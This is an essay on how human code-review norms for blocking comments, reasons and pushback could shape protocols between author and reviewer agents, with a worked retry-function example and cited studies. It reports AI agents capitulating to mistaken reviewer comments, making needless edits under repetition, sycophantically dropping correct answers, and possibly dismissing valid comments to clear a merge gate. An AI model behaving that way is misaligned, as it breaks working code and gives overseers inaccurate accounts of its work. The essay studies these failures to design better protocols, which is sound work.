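# Pushback norms in human code review as templates for agent protocols

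## How code review works, between people and between agents

In code review, someone other than the author examines a piece of code, usually before it joins the shared copy that the whole project uses. Teams do this to find defects, keep code easy to maintain and spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. They review one change at a time, where a change is a self-contained set of edits. The code-hosting site GitHub calls a change a pull request, its competitor GitLab calls it a merge request, and Google calls it a changelist or CL.

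Review also routinely produces disagreement. When a reviewer asks for an edit that the author thinks is mistaken, the team needs a way to find out who is right or, if it can't, to decide whose view stands. Software teams have working norms for this. Language-model agents now write and review changes too, sometimes with no person as either author or reviewer, and it is an open question which of the human norms would be useful in those reviews.

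Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* is a widely read statement of those norms, and Google describes it as the canonical account of its own review processes and policies. The oldest files in its public repository date from September 2019. *Google's Code Reviewer Guide* (Davis, 2019) recommended it to the developers of Pulp, an open-source project, on 1 October that year. The repository now appears to be archived, which prevents further edits but does not withdraw the text. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that GitHub shows it as archived and read-only since 21 November 2025. The software directory Project Awesome also marks it as archived but gives no date, so the blog is the only source here for the exact day.

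### From first draft to merge

*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes the code review process at Google, where most reviews run through an in-house tool also called Critique. The process is much the same in other tools.

The author edits a private copy of the code and uploads a snapshot of it. Automatic analysers check the snapshot for style violations and likely bugs. Once satisfied, the author sends the change to one or more reviewers. A reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and attaches comments to particular lines. Critique keeps these comments as drafts until the reviewer publishes them as a batch, so that the author receives the reviewer's complete response at once.

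The author can then respond to each comment by editing the code, replying in words, or both, and upload a new snapshot, which the reviewer can compare with the old one. The most common reply, "Done", has its own button. This exchange may repeat several times. When the reviewers are satisfied, they mark the change LGTM, for "looks good to me". The author, not the reviewer, then merges the change into the shared code if a final set of automatic checks finds no problem.

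Most reviews are short. *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of three rounds in Google's logs, where a round is one batch of comments from either side. The median review took four minutes of the reviewers' active time and thirteen of the author's. At the 90th percentile, reviews took nine rounds, 48 minutes for the reviewers and 112 for the author, though some of those long reviews were mentoring rather than quarrels. Almost every change that enters review at Google is eventually merged, so authors and reviewers mostly argue about a change's final form and seldom about whether to merge it.

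Critique makes approval a hard requirement. Only a reviewer can grant it, and the reviewer can revoke it at any time before the merge. Resolving comments is a soft requirement, since the author can mark a comment resolved while replying to it. Sadowski and colleagues explain that reviewers often approve a change with comments still open and never check what became of them, which leaves the author to address them in good faith.

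### Three approvals

Google requires three kinds of approval. One is for correctness. Another engineer, often but not necessarily a teammate, checks that the code is appropriate and does what the author claims. This is the LGTM in the strict sense, and every change needs one so that at least two people have looked at it. Another approval is for ownership. One of the listed owners of that part of the codebase must agree that the code is right for it.

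The last approval is for readability in the programming language, which at Google is a certification that developers earn by submitting code to developers who already hold it. Egelman and colleagues note that either the author or a reviewer of the change must be certified, so a certified author doesn't need anyone else's readability approval. Most reviews still involve only two people, because one reviewer can grant all the missing approvals.

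The division shows what kind of authority a comment has. An owner who doubts that a feature belongs in the codebase is making a judgment that Google has assigned to owners. Any engineer may point out a bug, and the author can check the claim against the code.

### Two senses of "pushback"

In Google's guide, pushback comes from the code's author, who disagrees with a reviewer's suggestion or complains that the reviewer is too strict, and gives reasons. Google's researchers use the same word for something close to the reverse, where the author is on the receiving end. Egelman and colleagues define it as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change, and *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) keeps that definition. The researchers therefore surveyed a feeling.

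Authors on a team might object often and with good reasons while nobody feels mistreated, or they might give in silently and resent it. From here on, pushback means an author's reasoned objection to a reviewer's comment, except where the researchers' sense is specified.

### The same loop with agents

*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, where it can read and write files and run commands and tests until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. An author agent is a coding agent that writes the change, and a reviewer agent is one that examines the change and comments on it. The orchestrator is an ordinary program that starts the agents, passes messages between them and enforces the rules kept outside the models, such as a limit on rounds or a list of tests that must pass.

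In a typical run, the orchestrator gives the author agent a task, and the author agent edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. The pull request triggers the reviewer agent, which receives the diff and any standing instructions, then posts its comments. The orchestrator adds these comments to the author agent's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. The author agent edits the code, replies, or does both, and the new version triggers another review. The loop stops when the reviewer agent has no more comments or the orchestrator reaches its limit.

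In some places, agents already routinely review agent-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub up to April 2026 and found at least one AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. People may also have reviewed those changes, since the dataset covers only AI reviews. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of an internal product over five months, about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review the pull requests but did not have to, and Codex had instructions to keep revising until all the agent reviewers were satisfied.

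That last instruction caused trouble. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalled that the author agent was at first "willing to be bullied" by the reviewer agent, and some reviews failed to converge. The team changed both agents' prompts and told the author agent that it could defer a comment or push back, which human engineers already know when they start the job.

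Code review follows similar steps for humans and agents, but the participants know different things. OpenAI gives the example of renaming a field in a service's responses, which can break other programs that rely on the old name, even though it looks like tidying. An experienced reviewer may remember why the name has to stay, but an agent new to the service probably won't know. Lopopolo says more bluntly that whatever an agent cannot reach in its context does not exist for it. The usual remedy is to write the knowledge down. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, both writes and reviews changes, and since June 2026 its reviewer has read standing guidance from a file in the repository called AGENTS.md (GitHub, 2026).

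Among people, author and reviewer bring different memories to the same diff, and much of the value of review comes from that difference. Two agents may have read the same files and nothing else. They may even be the same product: in 208,145 of the pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb studied, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. (One product can run several models, so this need not mean one model on both sides.)

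Agents also retain less from one round to the next than human authors, who remember earlier arguments. Copilot's author agent works in what GitHub calls an ephemeral environment, which lasts only as long as the job. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic agent that audits the reviewer agent's comments and is started afresh for each review. Continuity in such systems has to come from text: the code, the comment thread, and, in Qiu and Gill's design, a change log that the author agent updates with each version. If the orchestrator doesn't pass the thread along, a reviewer agent can repeat in round two a comment that the author agent correctly refuted in round one. When a person rejects a finished change, the orchestrator used by OpenAI's team discards the whole attempt and starts from scratch, which few human authors would accept.

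The power to merge varies more among agents than among people. On GitHub, a person who asks Copilot for a change cannot also give the required approval, so another reviewer must, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Until recently, that reviewer had to be a person if Copilot was the only agent available. Since 1 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's own approval can count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. Lopopolo reports that agents at OpenAI often merge their own pull requests, although a person still decides when to release the software.

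Reviewer agents also comment on a narrower range of topics than human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that more than 95% of agents' comments concern defects or improvements to the code, whereas human reviewers also ask questions to understand the change, discuss testing and pass on knowledge. A norm meant to help a junior colleague learn is less useful in the agent loop.

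### An invented change with four comments

The following example is invented. A team wants its download function to retry a failed download up to three times, one second apart. The function already returns null, the value that stands for "nothing", when it receives no web address, and other code depends on that. The author submits this:

```
 1  async function download(url, maxRetries = 3) {
 2    if (url == null) return null;
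 3    let n = 0;
 4    while (true) {
 5      try {
 6        return await fetchFile(url);
 7      } catch (err) {
 8        n = n + 1;
 9        if (n >= maxRetries) throw err;
10        await sleep(1000);
11      }
12    }
13  }
```

The reviewer leaves four comments.

- **A**, on line 6: "`url` might be null here. Please add a check."
- **B**, on line 9: "This gives up one retry too early."
- **C**, on line 3: "I'd call this `failures`, not `n`."
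- **D**, on line 10: "Callers should be able to configure the waiting scheme: fixed, exponential or random."

Comment A is wrong, because the check is on line 2, four lines above. Comment B is right, because the third failure brings `n` to 3, the test on line 9 succeeds, and the function gives up after the first attempt and only two retries. Changing `>=` to `>` fixes it. Comment C is a preference about a name, and the program runs the same either way. Comment D makes no false claim about the code, but nobody asked for the feature, and it would add options to test and maintain.

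According to GitHub's announcement, since August 2026 a user who closes one of Copilot's review comments can give the reason as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". These labels roughly describe the right replies. A should be closed as "Incorrect" and B as "Addressed". D fits "Won't fix", at least until an owner of the code says otherwise, and C could go either way.

### False reversals and missed corrections

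An author who gives way to a mistaken comment capitulates. This is sometimes harmless. If the author answers A by adding a second null check just before line 6, the new check is redundant and never fires, so the function behaves as before. A capitulation that breaks something that was correct is a false reversal. Suppose the author thinks the comment means the existing check is in the wrong place, deletes line 2, and puts a check that throws an error inside the `try` block. A missing address now triggers the retries, and after the last one fails the caller gets an error instead of null.

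The opposite error is a missed correction, a real defect left unfixed after a valid comment pointed it out. An author makes this error by answering B with "the loop handles three attempts, as specified" and leaving line 9 unchanged. The reply sounds reasonable because three attempts and three retries are easy to confuse.

A rule aimed at only one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. "Make every edit the reviewer requests" ensures that the author acts on B, but also on A and D. "Edit only if you are convinced" protects line 2, but the author presumably thought line 9 was correct when writing it and may need a lot of convincing to change it.

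Some arithmetic makes the trade plain. Take V comments that point out real defects and M that are mistaken. Let the author accept a share a of the valid comments and a share b of the mistaken ones, and let h be the share of capitulations that do harm. Then

missed corrections = V(1 − a), and false reversals = M × b × h.

Suppose an author receives 70 valid comments and 30 mistaken ones, and h is one third (all invented figures). An author who accepts everything has no missed corrections and 10 false reversals. One who accepts half of the comments regardless of merit has 35 missed corrections and 5 false reversals. Instructions to be more agreeable or more stubborn are likely to move a and b in the same direction, so one error falls as the other rises. Both errors fall together only if the author gets better at telling valid comments from mistaken ones, for example by rereading line 2 or running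 a test that counts the retries. An author who accepts 63 of the valid comments and 3 of the mistaken ones has 7 missed corrections and 1 false reversal.

For the same reason, the rate at which authors act on comments is hard to interpret by itself. OpenAI reports that 46% of its reviewer agent's comments on changes written entirely by Codex led to an edit, compared with 53% for changes written by people. In both cases, some of the edits could be false reversals, and some of the comments that led to no edit could be missed corrections.

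Giving way can also cause the error it seems to prevent. In one of Qiu and Gill's test cases, the reviewer agent approved a change, and the critic agent, acting as a second reviewer rather than the author, objected and pointed to a real bug. The reviewer agent replied confidently without citing any code, the critic agent withdrew its objection, and the final review omitted the bug.

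## Blocking and non-blocking comments

Comment B in the example reports a real bug and comment C proposes a nicer name, so the reviewer wants the author to treat them differently. Many teams mark the difference by calling some comments blocking. The author and the reviewer must settle a blocking comment before the change can merge. The author can do this by making the requested change or by showing that the comment is mistaken. The author may decline a non-blocking comment without delaying the merge.

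The term "blocking" tends to conflate severity, duty, and gating. Severity is how much harm the problem would do. Duty is whether the author has to act on the comment, now or later. Gating is whether the tool prevents the change from being merged while the comment stays open.

For B the three agree: the bug matters, the author should fix it, and the merge should wait. But suppose the reviewer also notices that `fetchFile`, which the change doesn't touch, writes users' passwords to a log. This leak is far worse than a missing retry, but it is already in the shared code, and holding back this change won't stop it. A sensible reviewer reports it as urgent, asks for a fix in a follow-up change, and marks the comment non-blocking. Conversely, a stray space harms nobody, but it blocks the merge if it makes a required formatting check fail.

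mkropat (2024), in *Banish the word “nitpick” from code reviews*, lists seven things a comment might ask of an author. One is work that the author must do as part of the same task but may leave to a follow-up change, so the duty is real and the gate is open. Another leaves the present code alone but asks for a different pattern in future. mkropat complains that GitHub's review page makes only one thing explicit, which is whether the reviewer thinks the whole change can merge.

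### How teams mark the difference

Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends short prefixes. "Nit" marks a minor point, "Optional" or "Consider" marks an idea that may be good but isn't strictly required, and "FYI" marks something to think about for the future. Google's definitions of "Nit" don't quite agree. The definition on that page includes "Technically you should do it", while Google's page on the standard of review, in the copy hosted by Slab, describes a nit as polish that authors "could choose to ignore". Colleagues can handle this inconsistency because they learn from one another how seriously the team takes a nit, but an author agent has only the wording in its instructions.

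mkropat wants to ban the word. Once people call every optional remark a nit, a thoughtful suggestion about readability carries the same name as a complaint about brace placement, and reviewers get cover for posting whatever crosses their minds. mkropat would let reviewers comment only on details that the team agrees are important, and would leave line length and whitespace to a linter, a program that checks style automatically.

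Conventional Comments is a more elaborate scheme. Each comment opens with a label for its kind, such as `praise`, `question` or `suggestion`. Decorations in brackets may follow, then the subject, then any discussion:

```
<label> [decorations]: <subject>

[discussion]
```

stevmachine's *Conventional Comments* uses a label for the kind of remark and decorations for whether it blocks acceptance. A comment marked `non-blocking` shouldn't prevent acceptance, one marked `blocking` should prevent it until someone resolves the comment, and `if-minor` means the author should make the edit only if it turns out to be small. The scheme has no standard mark for severity, but its fixed layout lets a program split a comment into named fields, which an orchestrator could use in its rules.

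GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines* adopt the format. Reviewers mark optional suggestions as non-blocking, and when only those remain, they move the merge request to its next stage instead of waiting for the author. GitLab also suggests approving the change before handing it back with non-blocking suggestions, so the author can accept or decline them without needing another approval.

The author must still answer non-blocking comments. At Google, the author must resolve all comments before merging, even after the reviewer's LGTM. Massa's *Conventional Comments* proposes a variant in which every comment needs a resolution before the merge but is non-blocking unless the reviewer marks it otherwise. The author can then resolve a comment by replying to decline the suggestion.

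*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied about 54,700 comments by review agents on GitHub and treated a comment as useful if a person marked its thread resolved. On a team that follows Massa's rule, that measure would count politely refused comments as useful.

Gerrit, a review tool widely used in open-source projects, marks the whole change instead of individual comments. Reviewers vote from −2 to +2, and in the standard configuration a change needs at least one +2 and no −2. According to Gerrit's documentation, a −1 means the reviewer would prefer that the change not be merged as it stands. The reviewer will accept it if someone else approves, so a −1 doesn't block the merge. A −2 carries over to every new version of the change, so it blocks the merge until the reviewer withdraws it.

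A −2 can be a different kind of objection from a −1. According to a 2013 message on the LibreOffice mailing list, a −1 in that project meant that the patch had faults which more work could fix, and a −2 meant that the voter opposed the idea itself. A committer could properly give a −2 to a flawless patch that removed the project's database component. Only committers could cast a −2. Gerrit has a separate label, "Verified", for automated builds and tests, and a −1 on that label does block the merge. The same number can therefore express a mild reservation or block a merge, depending on the rule that applies to it.

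### What an unmarked comment means

Reviewers forget to mark comments, so every scheme needs a default. Google warns that authors may take all unlabelled comments as mandatory. Nixpkgs, the package collection for the Nix package manager, chose the other default. Its contributing rules make comments non-blocking unless the reviewer submits them through GitHub's "Request changes" option, and they ask a reviewer who does so to remain available for discussion. Walther, who added the rule to the project's *CONTRIBUTING* file, gave the reason that explicit blocking would make it easier to discard certain nits. (Authors must still acknowledge the suggestions they decline.)

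Forgetting to mark a comment has different consequences under the two defaults. Suppose a reviewer writes 100 comments, 20 of which should block a merge, and forgets one in ten of the marks needed to override the default. If comments block by default, the reviewer has to mark 80 as non-blocking and forgets 8, so 8 minor comments hold up merges unnecessarily. If comments don't block by default, the reviewer has to mark 20 as blocking and forgets 2, so 2 serious problems don't block a merge.

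Whether eight delays are worse than two escaped bugs depends on the project. The non-blocking default suits a project like nixpkgs, where anyone can comment on any pull request and the author may not know how much weight to give the comment. For a small team reviewing payment code, I expect most people would prefer the delays.

It is easy to stop reviewer agents from forgetting to label a comment as blocking or non-blocking. The orchestrator can reject any comment without a blocking field and make the agent fill it in. Wrong labels are harder to catch, because an agent that misjudges the code will probably misjudge the label too.

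Another objection to labels is that they make reviews less warm. In *On Code Reviews*, hfitz came to this view after talking with someone who had received labelled comments, and concluded that the labels had little other effect. But hfitz still marks nits and blocking comments, because those marks help the author focus on what matters. The objection therefore applies to labelling every comment by kind, and much less to telling the author which comments block the merge.

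### "Clean it up later"

An author who agrees with a comment can still ask to address it later. Chromium's *Respectful Changes* lists this as one of three acceptable responses to a suggestion: adopt it, defer it to a later change with a bug number, or push back with more information.

Google is wary of letting authors defer clean-up. *Handling pushback in code reviews* warns that clean-up becomes less likely the longer an author waits after writing the original change, and that it usually never happens unless it follows immediately. Google attributes this to developers losing track of the promise amid other work, not to irresponsibility.

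Its remedy depends on where the problem came from. If the change introduces complexity, the author must clean it up before merging, except in an emergency. If the change only exposes a problem in the surrounding code, the author may postpone the fix but should file a bug and take personal responsibility for it. The author can also leave a TODO comment that refers to the bug. Cockroach Labs' *Can I still commit/merge code if there is still work left* recommends both an issue and a TODO where possible, and requires unfinished cases to return an explicit error so that users notice the gap.

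Google's remedy of having the author file a bug and self-assign it works only if the author will still be there to fix it. An author agent can file the bug in seconds, but it can't return to the work if its environment disappears when the job ends. The orchestrator then has to start a new run from the bug, and the bug report has to contain the reasoning from the comment thread, because the new run will have no other record of it.

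Google's busy developers rarely clean up straight away, but an agent orchestrator can queue the follow-up before it closes the original job. CodeRabbit (2026), which sells an AI reviewer, already offers a command that puts the fixes for review comments into a separate pull request stacked on the first one. A TODO comment is a weaker substitute, because a later agent may read it only by accident or act on it in the middle of an unrelated task.

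### Severity grades in AI review tools

Most current AI reviewers grade their comments, but few of the grades block a merge on their own. Anthropic's *Code Review* uses "Important" for a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change didn't introduce, like the password leak above. Its GitHub check always returns a neutral result, so even an Important finding doesn't block the merge. A team that wants to block merges has to write its own rule based on the number of findings at each grade.

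CodeRabbit uses five severity grades, from Critical down to Info. Since October 2026, its command-line tool can return a failure code when a review contains a major or critical finding, so a script or agent can stop without interpreting the comments. Administrators can also block merges while serious security comments remain unresolved, but they must first make that check required in GitHub. GitHub (2026) labels Copilot's comments High, Medium or Low to help authors decide what to address and when.

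Other tools use severity to decide what the author sees. OpenAI's Codex posts only high-priority issues (P0 and P1) on GitHub. Qodo's *Configure Severity Levels and Inline Comment Thresholds in PRs* describes a severity threshold for inline comments, while the summary still lists everything. Qodo deliberately separates severity from whether an issue blocks a merge, since its middle severity level covers issues that are important but non-blocking.

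A grade measures how bad the problem would be if the comment were right, not how likely the comment is to be right. Comment A, which wrongly predicts a null value, could easily be graded High. CodeRabbit has begun to distinguish severity from likelihood. Since September, its command-line tool has counted unverified findings separately and shown them without a prompt for an AI to fix them.

People reject many of these comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified 56.3% of developers' feedback on CodeRabbit's reviews (17,500 cases) as rejection. The reasons included mistaken comments, personal preference and suggestions beyond the purpose of the change. The true rejection rate across all comments may well be lower, since a developer who agrees can fix the code without replying. Still, an author agent that treats every comment as an instruction would make many edits that people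 refuse.

### Whether a label restrains an author agent

A non-blocking label lets the author decline a request, which is useful only if the author has a reason to decline. For people, that reason is often effort. mkropat describes a programmer who happily renames a parameter while working alongside a colleague, but resents the same request a week later, when it means setting aside other work, switching branches and waiting for the build. An author agent has little of that reluctance, because the request is already in its context and it can easily make the change.

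*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested agents on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, because refactoring has no natural end. When a user kept repeating the request, agents kept editing even after the code no longer warranted any change. The study also cites CodeTaste, a benchmark in which models did better when told exactly what to change than when asked vaguely for improvements. A comment that only asks for tidier code may therefore be riskier to pass to an author agent than one that specifies the edit.

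Many of the early edits may have been worthwhile, so the other 85% doesn't measure needless work. The requests also came from a user, with no label saying that the agent could decline. The experiment shows that these models seldom decide for themselves that the code is good enough, but it didn't test whether labeling a request "non-blocking" would change that.

Extra edits sometimes help. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined what coding agents do after their tests pass, and compared the results with those of a rule that stops them once the tests have passed twice. The agent program SWE-agent went on to change its code in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped. Those changes repaired slightly more than they broke, with a net gain of about 8 repairs per 100 changes, so stopping early lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash,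 the changes led to a net loss of 18 per 100, and stopping early raised the score by 0.9 points. The value of one more round depends on the model, so a team would have to measure it on its own agents.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) assessed the relevance, clarity and conciseness of bots' comments on agent-written changes. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary, the study covered 7,416 comments on 4,532 pull requests and found that a higher volume of comments went with lower quality and slower resolution. This is a correlation, and large or messy changes could cause all three. But it gives an orchestrator a reason to limit minor comments, especially when the author agent is likely to act on each one.

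None of these experiments gave agents the same comments with and without labels, so the effect of a label alone remains unmeasured. Until someone measures it, it is safer to assume that the orchestrator has to enforce the distinction between blocking and non-blocking comments. It could withhold non-blocking comments from the author agent, or apply GitLab's rule mechanically and end the loop when no blocking comment remains. Anthropic suggests a less strict approach, in which its reviewer posts at most five nits and no new ones after the first review. That is still an instruction to a model, though a program could easily check whether the model followed it.

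Withholding comments can cause missed corrections. A reviewer agent might grade comment B as minor because two retries instead of three seems like a small difference, and the author agent would then never see it. A safer filter would let through any claim that the code fails its specification, whatever its grade, and withhold only preferences and suggestions for new features.

### The four comments with labels

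In the Conventional Comments format, a reviewer agent might label the example like this:

```
A  issue (blocking): `url` might be null here.
B  issue (blocking): This gives up one retry too early.
C  nitpick (non-blocking): I'd call this `failures`, not `n`.
D  suggestion (non-blocking): Make the waiting scheme configurable.
```

For B, the author agent correctly changes `>=` to `>` on line 9, a test confirms three retries, and the comment no longer blocks the merge.

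A has the same label but is wrong. The author agent should point to the check on line 2, but the gate now gives it an incentive to close the comment as fast as possible. With some tools, the easiest way to do that is to edit the code. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't respond to replies on its comments, and according to its documentation, authors should fix the code and push a new version. If a team builds a gate on that reviewer's Important findings and provides no way to contest them, an author agent that is right may still have to add a useless null check. But if the agent can close comments itself, it could dismiss B just as easily as A. CodeRabbit lets authors resolve its comments on their own pull requests by default, and since 1 October teams have been able to turn that off.

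The label on C works only if something acts on it. An author agent that sees the comment will probably rename `n` on lines 3, 8 and 9. This does no harm if it catches every use, but it creates a new version for the reviewer agent to examine. If the orchestrator withholds C from the author agent, `n` keeps its name and the change merges a round earlier.

The author agent should decline D and file no issue for it unless an owner of the code wants the feature. Deferral suits work that somebody has already decided to do. Among people, filing D for later would usually be harmless, because nobody would pick it up and the team would eventually close it. But an orchestrator that turns every filed issue into a new job would start an author agent on the configurable waiting scheme, and the next change would add options the team never asked for.

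## What the reviewer owes: reasons, and a second look when challenged

A blocking label means the merge has to wait, but it doesn't show that the requested edit is right. Many teams expect the reviewer to give reasons for the edit. This duty to justify gives the author some way to judge the request.

Reviewers can do this more or less thoroughly. The table shows comment B at four grades of support.

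| Grade | Comment B at this grade | What the author can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare demand | "Please fix line 9." | Nothing in particular. The author has to search the line for a fault that may not exist. |
| Stated reason | "This gives up one retry too early." | Whether the claim is true, although the author has to find the evidence. |
| Citation | "The task asks for three retries. `n` counts failures, and line 9 throws when `n` reaches 3, after only two retries." | Whether the task and the code match the description, and whether the conclusion follows. |
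| Demonstration | A test with a `fetchFile` that always fails. `download` calls it three times, and the test expects four. | The result, by running the test, and whether four is the right number to expect. |

For a comment about style, the citation is usually to a written rule instead of the code.

The grades measure how much the author can check, not how likely the reviewer is to be right. An expert who demands a change without giving reasons may be correct, and a reviewer who cites sources carefully may still reach a false conclusion. Some good comments can't reach the top grade, because no test can show that `failures` is a better name than `n` or that a design will be awkward to extend next year.

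### Reasons in human reviews

Under Google's guide, reviewers should help authors understand the reasons for their comments, though not every comment needs an explanation. For *Explaining Explanations*, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) read the first comment in 793 review threads from five of Google's open-source projects, including Android and Chromium. Of these comments, 42% made a suggestion without a reason, 38% gave a suggestion and a reason, 10% gave only a reason, and the rest gave neither. One comment read only "ASSERT", which the author had to understand as an instruction to replace "EXPECT".

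Bare demands like that one often work. The study kept only comments that a decision tree classed as useful, and the tree relied heavily on whether the code changed afterwards. Many authors evidently acted without a reason from the reviewer, presumably because they could supply it themselves. When they can't, they ask for one. In one Chromium thread the reviewer wrote only "Let's remove this", the author asked why, and the reviewer settled it by pointing to a similar example. In another, the reviewer asked the author to declare a member variable and named a benefit. The author questioned this too and made the edit only after the reviewer cited a project rule.

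Widyasari and colleagues sorted 298 of reviewers' explanations and found that 40% named an issue with the code, 25% named a benefit of the suggested edit, and only 10% appealed to a rule or principle. Experienced reviewers explained themselves no more often than novices, but they used a wider range of explanations and were more likely to discuss future consequences.

Developers seem to expect reviewers to give at least a reason. For *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 103 people with code review experience. They classed a reason or some context as essential because enough respondents mentioned it, and classed references to documents or code as optional. They also examined 2,438 comments from open-source projects and judged 19.3% insufficiently informative. One was "This change is not correct", with no explanation of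 what was wrong.

Having to give reasons can improve a comment before the author sees it. *Code Review Comments* (2018) argues that reviewers who have to argue for an edit must first spell out the reasoning to themselves. A reviewer trying to explain comment A might reread the function, notice the check on line 2, and delete the comment.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has a strict form of the duty. A qualified voter can veto a code change with a single −1, which nobody can override. But the veto is valid only if the voter gives a technical justification showing why the change is bad, for example that it opens a security hole or slows the program down. Under this rule a reviewer could not block the retry change with comment D, because a wish for more options doesn't show that anything is wrong with the present code. The rule is weaker against a reviewer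 whose technical reason is mistaken, since that veto stands until the voter withdraws it.

### When the author objects

According to Google's page on handling pushback, the reviewer should first consider whether the author is right, since the author is often closer to the code. If the author's argument makes sense, the reviewer should say so and drop the point. Otherwise the reviewer should show an understanding of the author's reply and give more information about why the edit is needed. A reviewer who thinks the gain in code health is worth the extra work should keep arguing for the edit, even if that takes a few rounds.

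Suppose the author answers comment B with "the loop handles three attempts, as specified". The reviewer could reply "the task says three retries, and the first attempt isn't a retry", which identifies the misunderstanding. Repeating that the function gives up too early would not answer the author.

This guidance helps human reviewers who are too proud to drop a bad comment, or too tired or timid to defend a good one. Reviewer agents have different weaknesses. Some never take a second look, like Anthropic's reviewer, which doesn't respond to replies. Others may give way too readily, and telling them to start by considering whether the author is right could make that worse.

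The advice to keep arguing is also risky with agents, because an author agent may give in to repetition alone. *Your Wish Is My Commit* found that agents repeatedly asked to refactor even undid their own work. GPT-5.4 removed up to 13 elements per codebase that it had added on earlier turns. A reviewer agent could therefore get its edit accepted by repeating itself, whether or not the edit was right.

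An orchestrator can enforce part of Google's guidance by requiring new information in every round. If the reviewer agent's second message adds no line, rule or test to the first, the orchestrator can refuse to pass it on. This stops plain repetition, but it won't show whether the new information answers the objection.

### Reasons that cost nothing to write

A long explanation from a human reviewer is weak evidence that they studied the code, because it takes time to write. Language models greatly reduce that time. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured the effect in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, an application tailored to the job suggested an able worker. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved the worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from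 $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

The same mechanism applies in code review, although a reviewer who works beside the author has less need to impress than someone in a job market. A reviewer agent can write three confident paragraphs about one comment as easily as another, so the author agent can learn almost nothing from an explanation's length and polish.

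Models can also produce whichever kind of reason a team asks for. Widyasari and colleagues gave ChatGPT comments from real human code reviews and asked it to rewrite each one with a specified type of explanation, such as a rule or a test scenario. Their evaluators judged that it produced the right type in 88 of 90 cases. Almost all of the explanations were also correct. The experiment didn't test what happens when the original comment is wrong, but it suggests that an orchestrator can't screen out bad comments by requiring a particular type of explanation.

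However, a reason can be useful even if it took no effort to write. "Line 9 throws when `n` reaches 3" is true or false regardless of who wrote it or how long it took. An author agent gets the full benefit of the citation if it looks at line 9. The danger is that it will find the argument plausible and make the edit without looking.

### How wrong reasoning affects models

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models give way more often when a challenge includes reasons. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions in subjects such as logic and medicine, and selected those on which two models disagreed. They then challenged one model with the other's answer in a second turn of conversation. The challenged model's original answer was right about half the time. Some challenges included the other model's full reasoning, some included half of it, and some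 gave only the answer.

| Challenge | Dropped a right answer | Accepted the challenge when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Models were nearly three times as likely to abandon a right answer when given full reasoning as when given the answer alone. This is the main evidence against asking reviewer agents for detailed reasons.

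But reasons also helped models accept good corrections. Compared with the answer alone, full reasoning raised acceptance by 34.7 percentage points when the model was wrong and by 28.8 points when it was right. If those rates held in code review, and a capitulation did as much harm as a missed correction, full reasons would reduce total errors whenever more than about 45% of comments were valid. A typical reviewer agent might well exceed that threshold, since *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* reports that developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects as invalid. The threshold would be lower if many capitulations were harmless, such as adding a redundant null check.

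Leaving out the reasons wouldn't protect the author agent either. The most persuasive challenge in the experiment was the blunt "The answer should be ...", which contained no argument. Unlike the reasoned challenges, it also didn't ask the model to assess the information, so the wording may explain some of the difference. The models still gave way more often when the challenger's reasoning was better than their own. Kim and Khashabi tested models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions, which offer no code to inspect or run, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current coding agents.

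More recent experiments suggest that the weakness persists. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested five Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon, with complaints that gave no failing case. In one test, the models judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, then read a mistaken complaint and reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so the complaint did not help them find real faults. Agents writing code over several turns made needless edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model.

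Arguments between equals can do similar damage among small models. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates between three copies of a four-billion-parameter model. When the copies disagreed at the start, wrong reasoning from the others swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. The debate lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.0%.

Telling agents to care about the truth doesn't seem to be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports an experiment in which the prompt promised debating agents a payoff for each correct answer. The agents switched from right to wrong answers about as often as they did without the promise, and in many cases more often.

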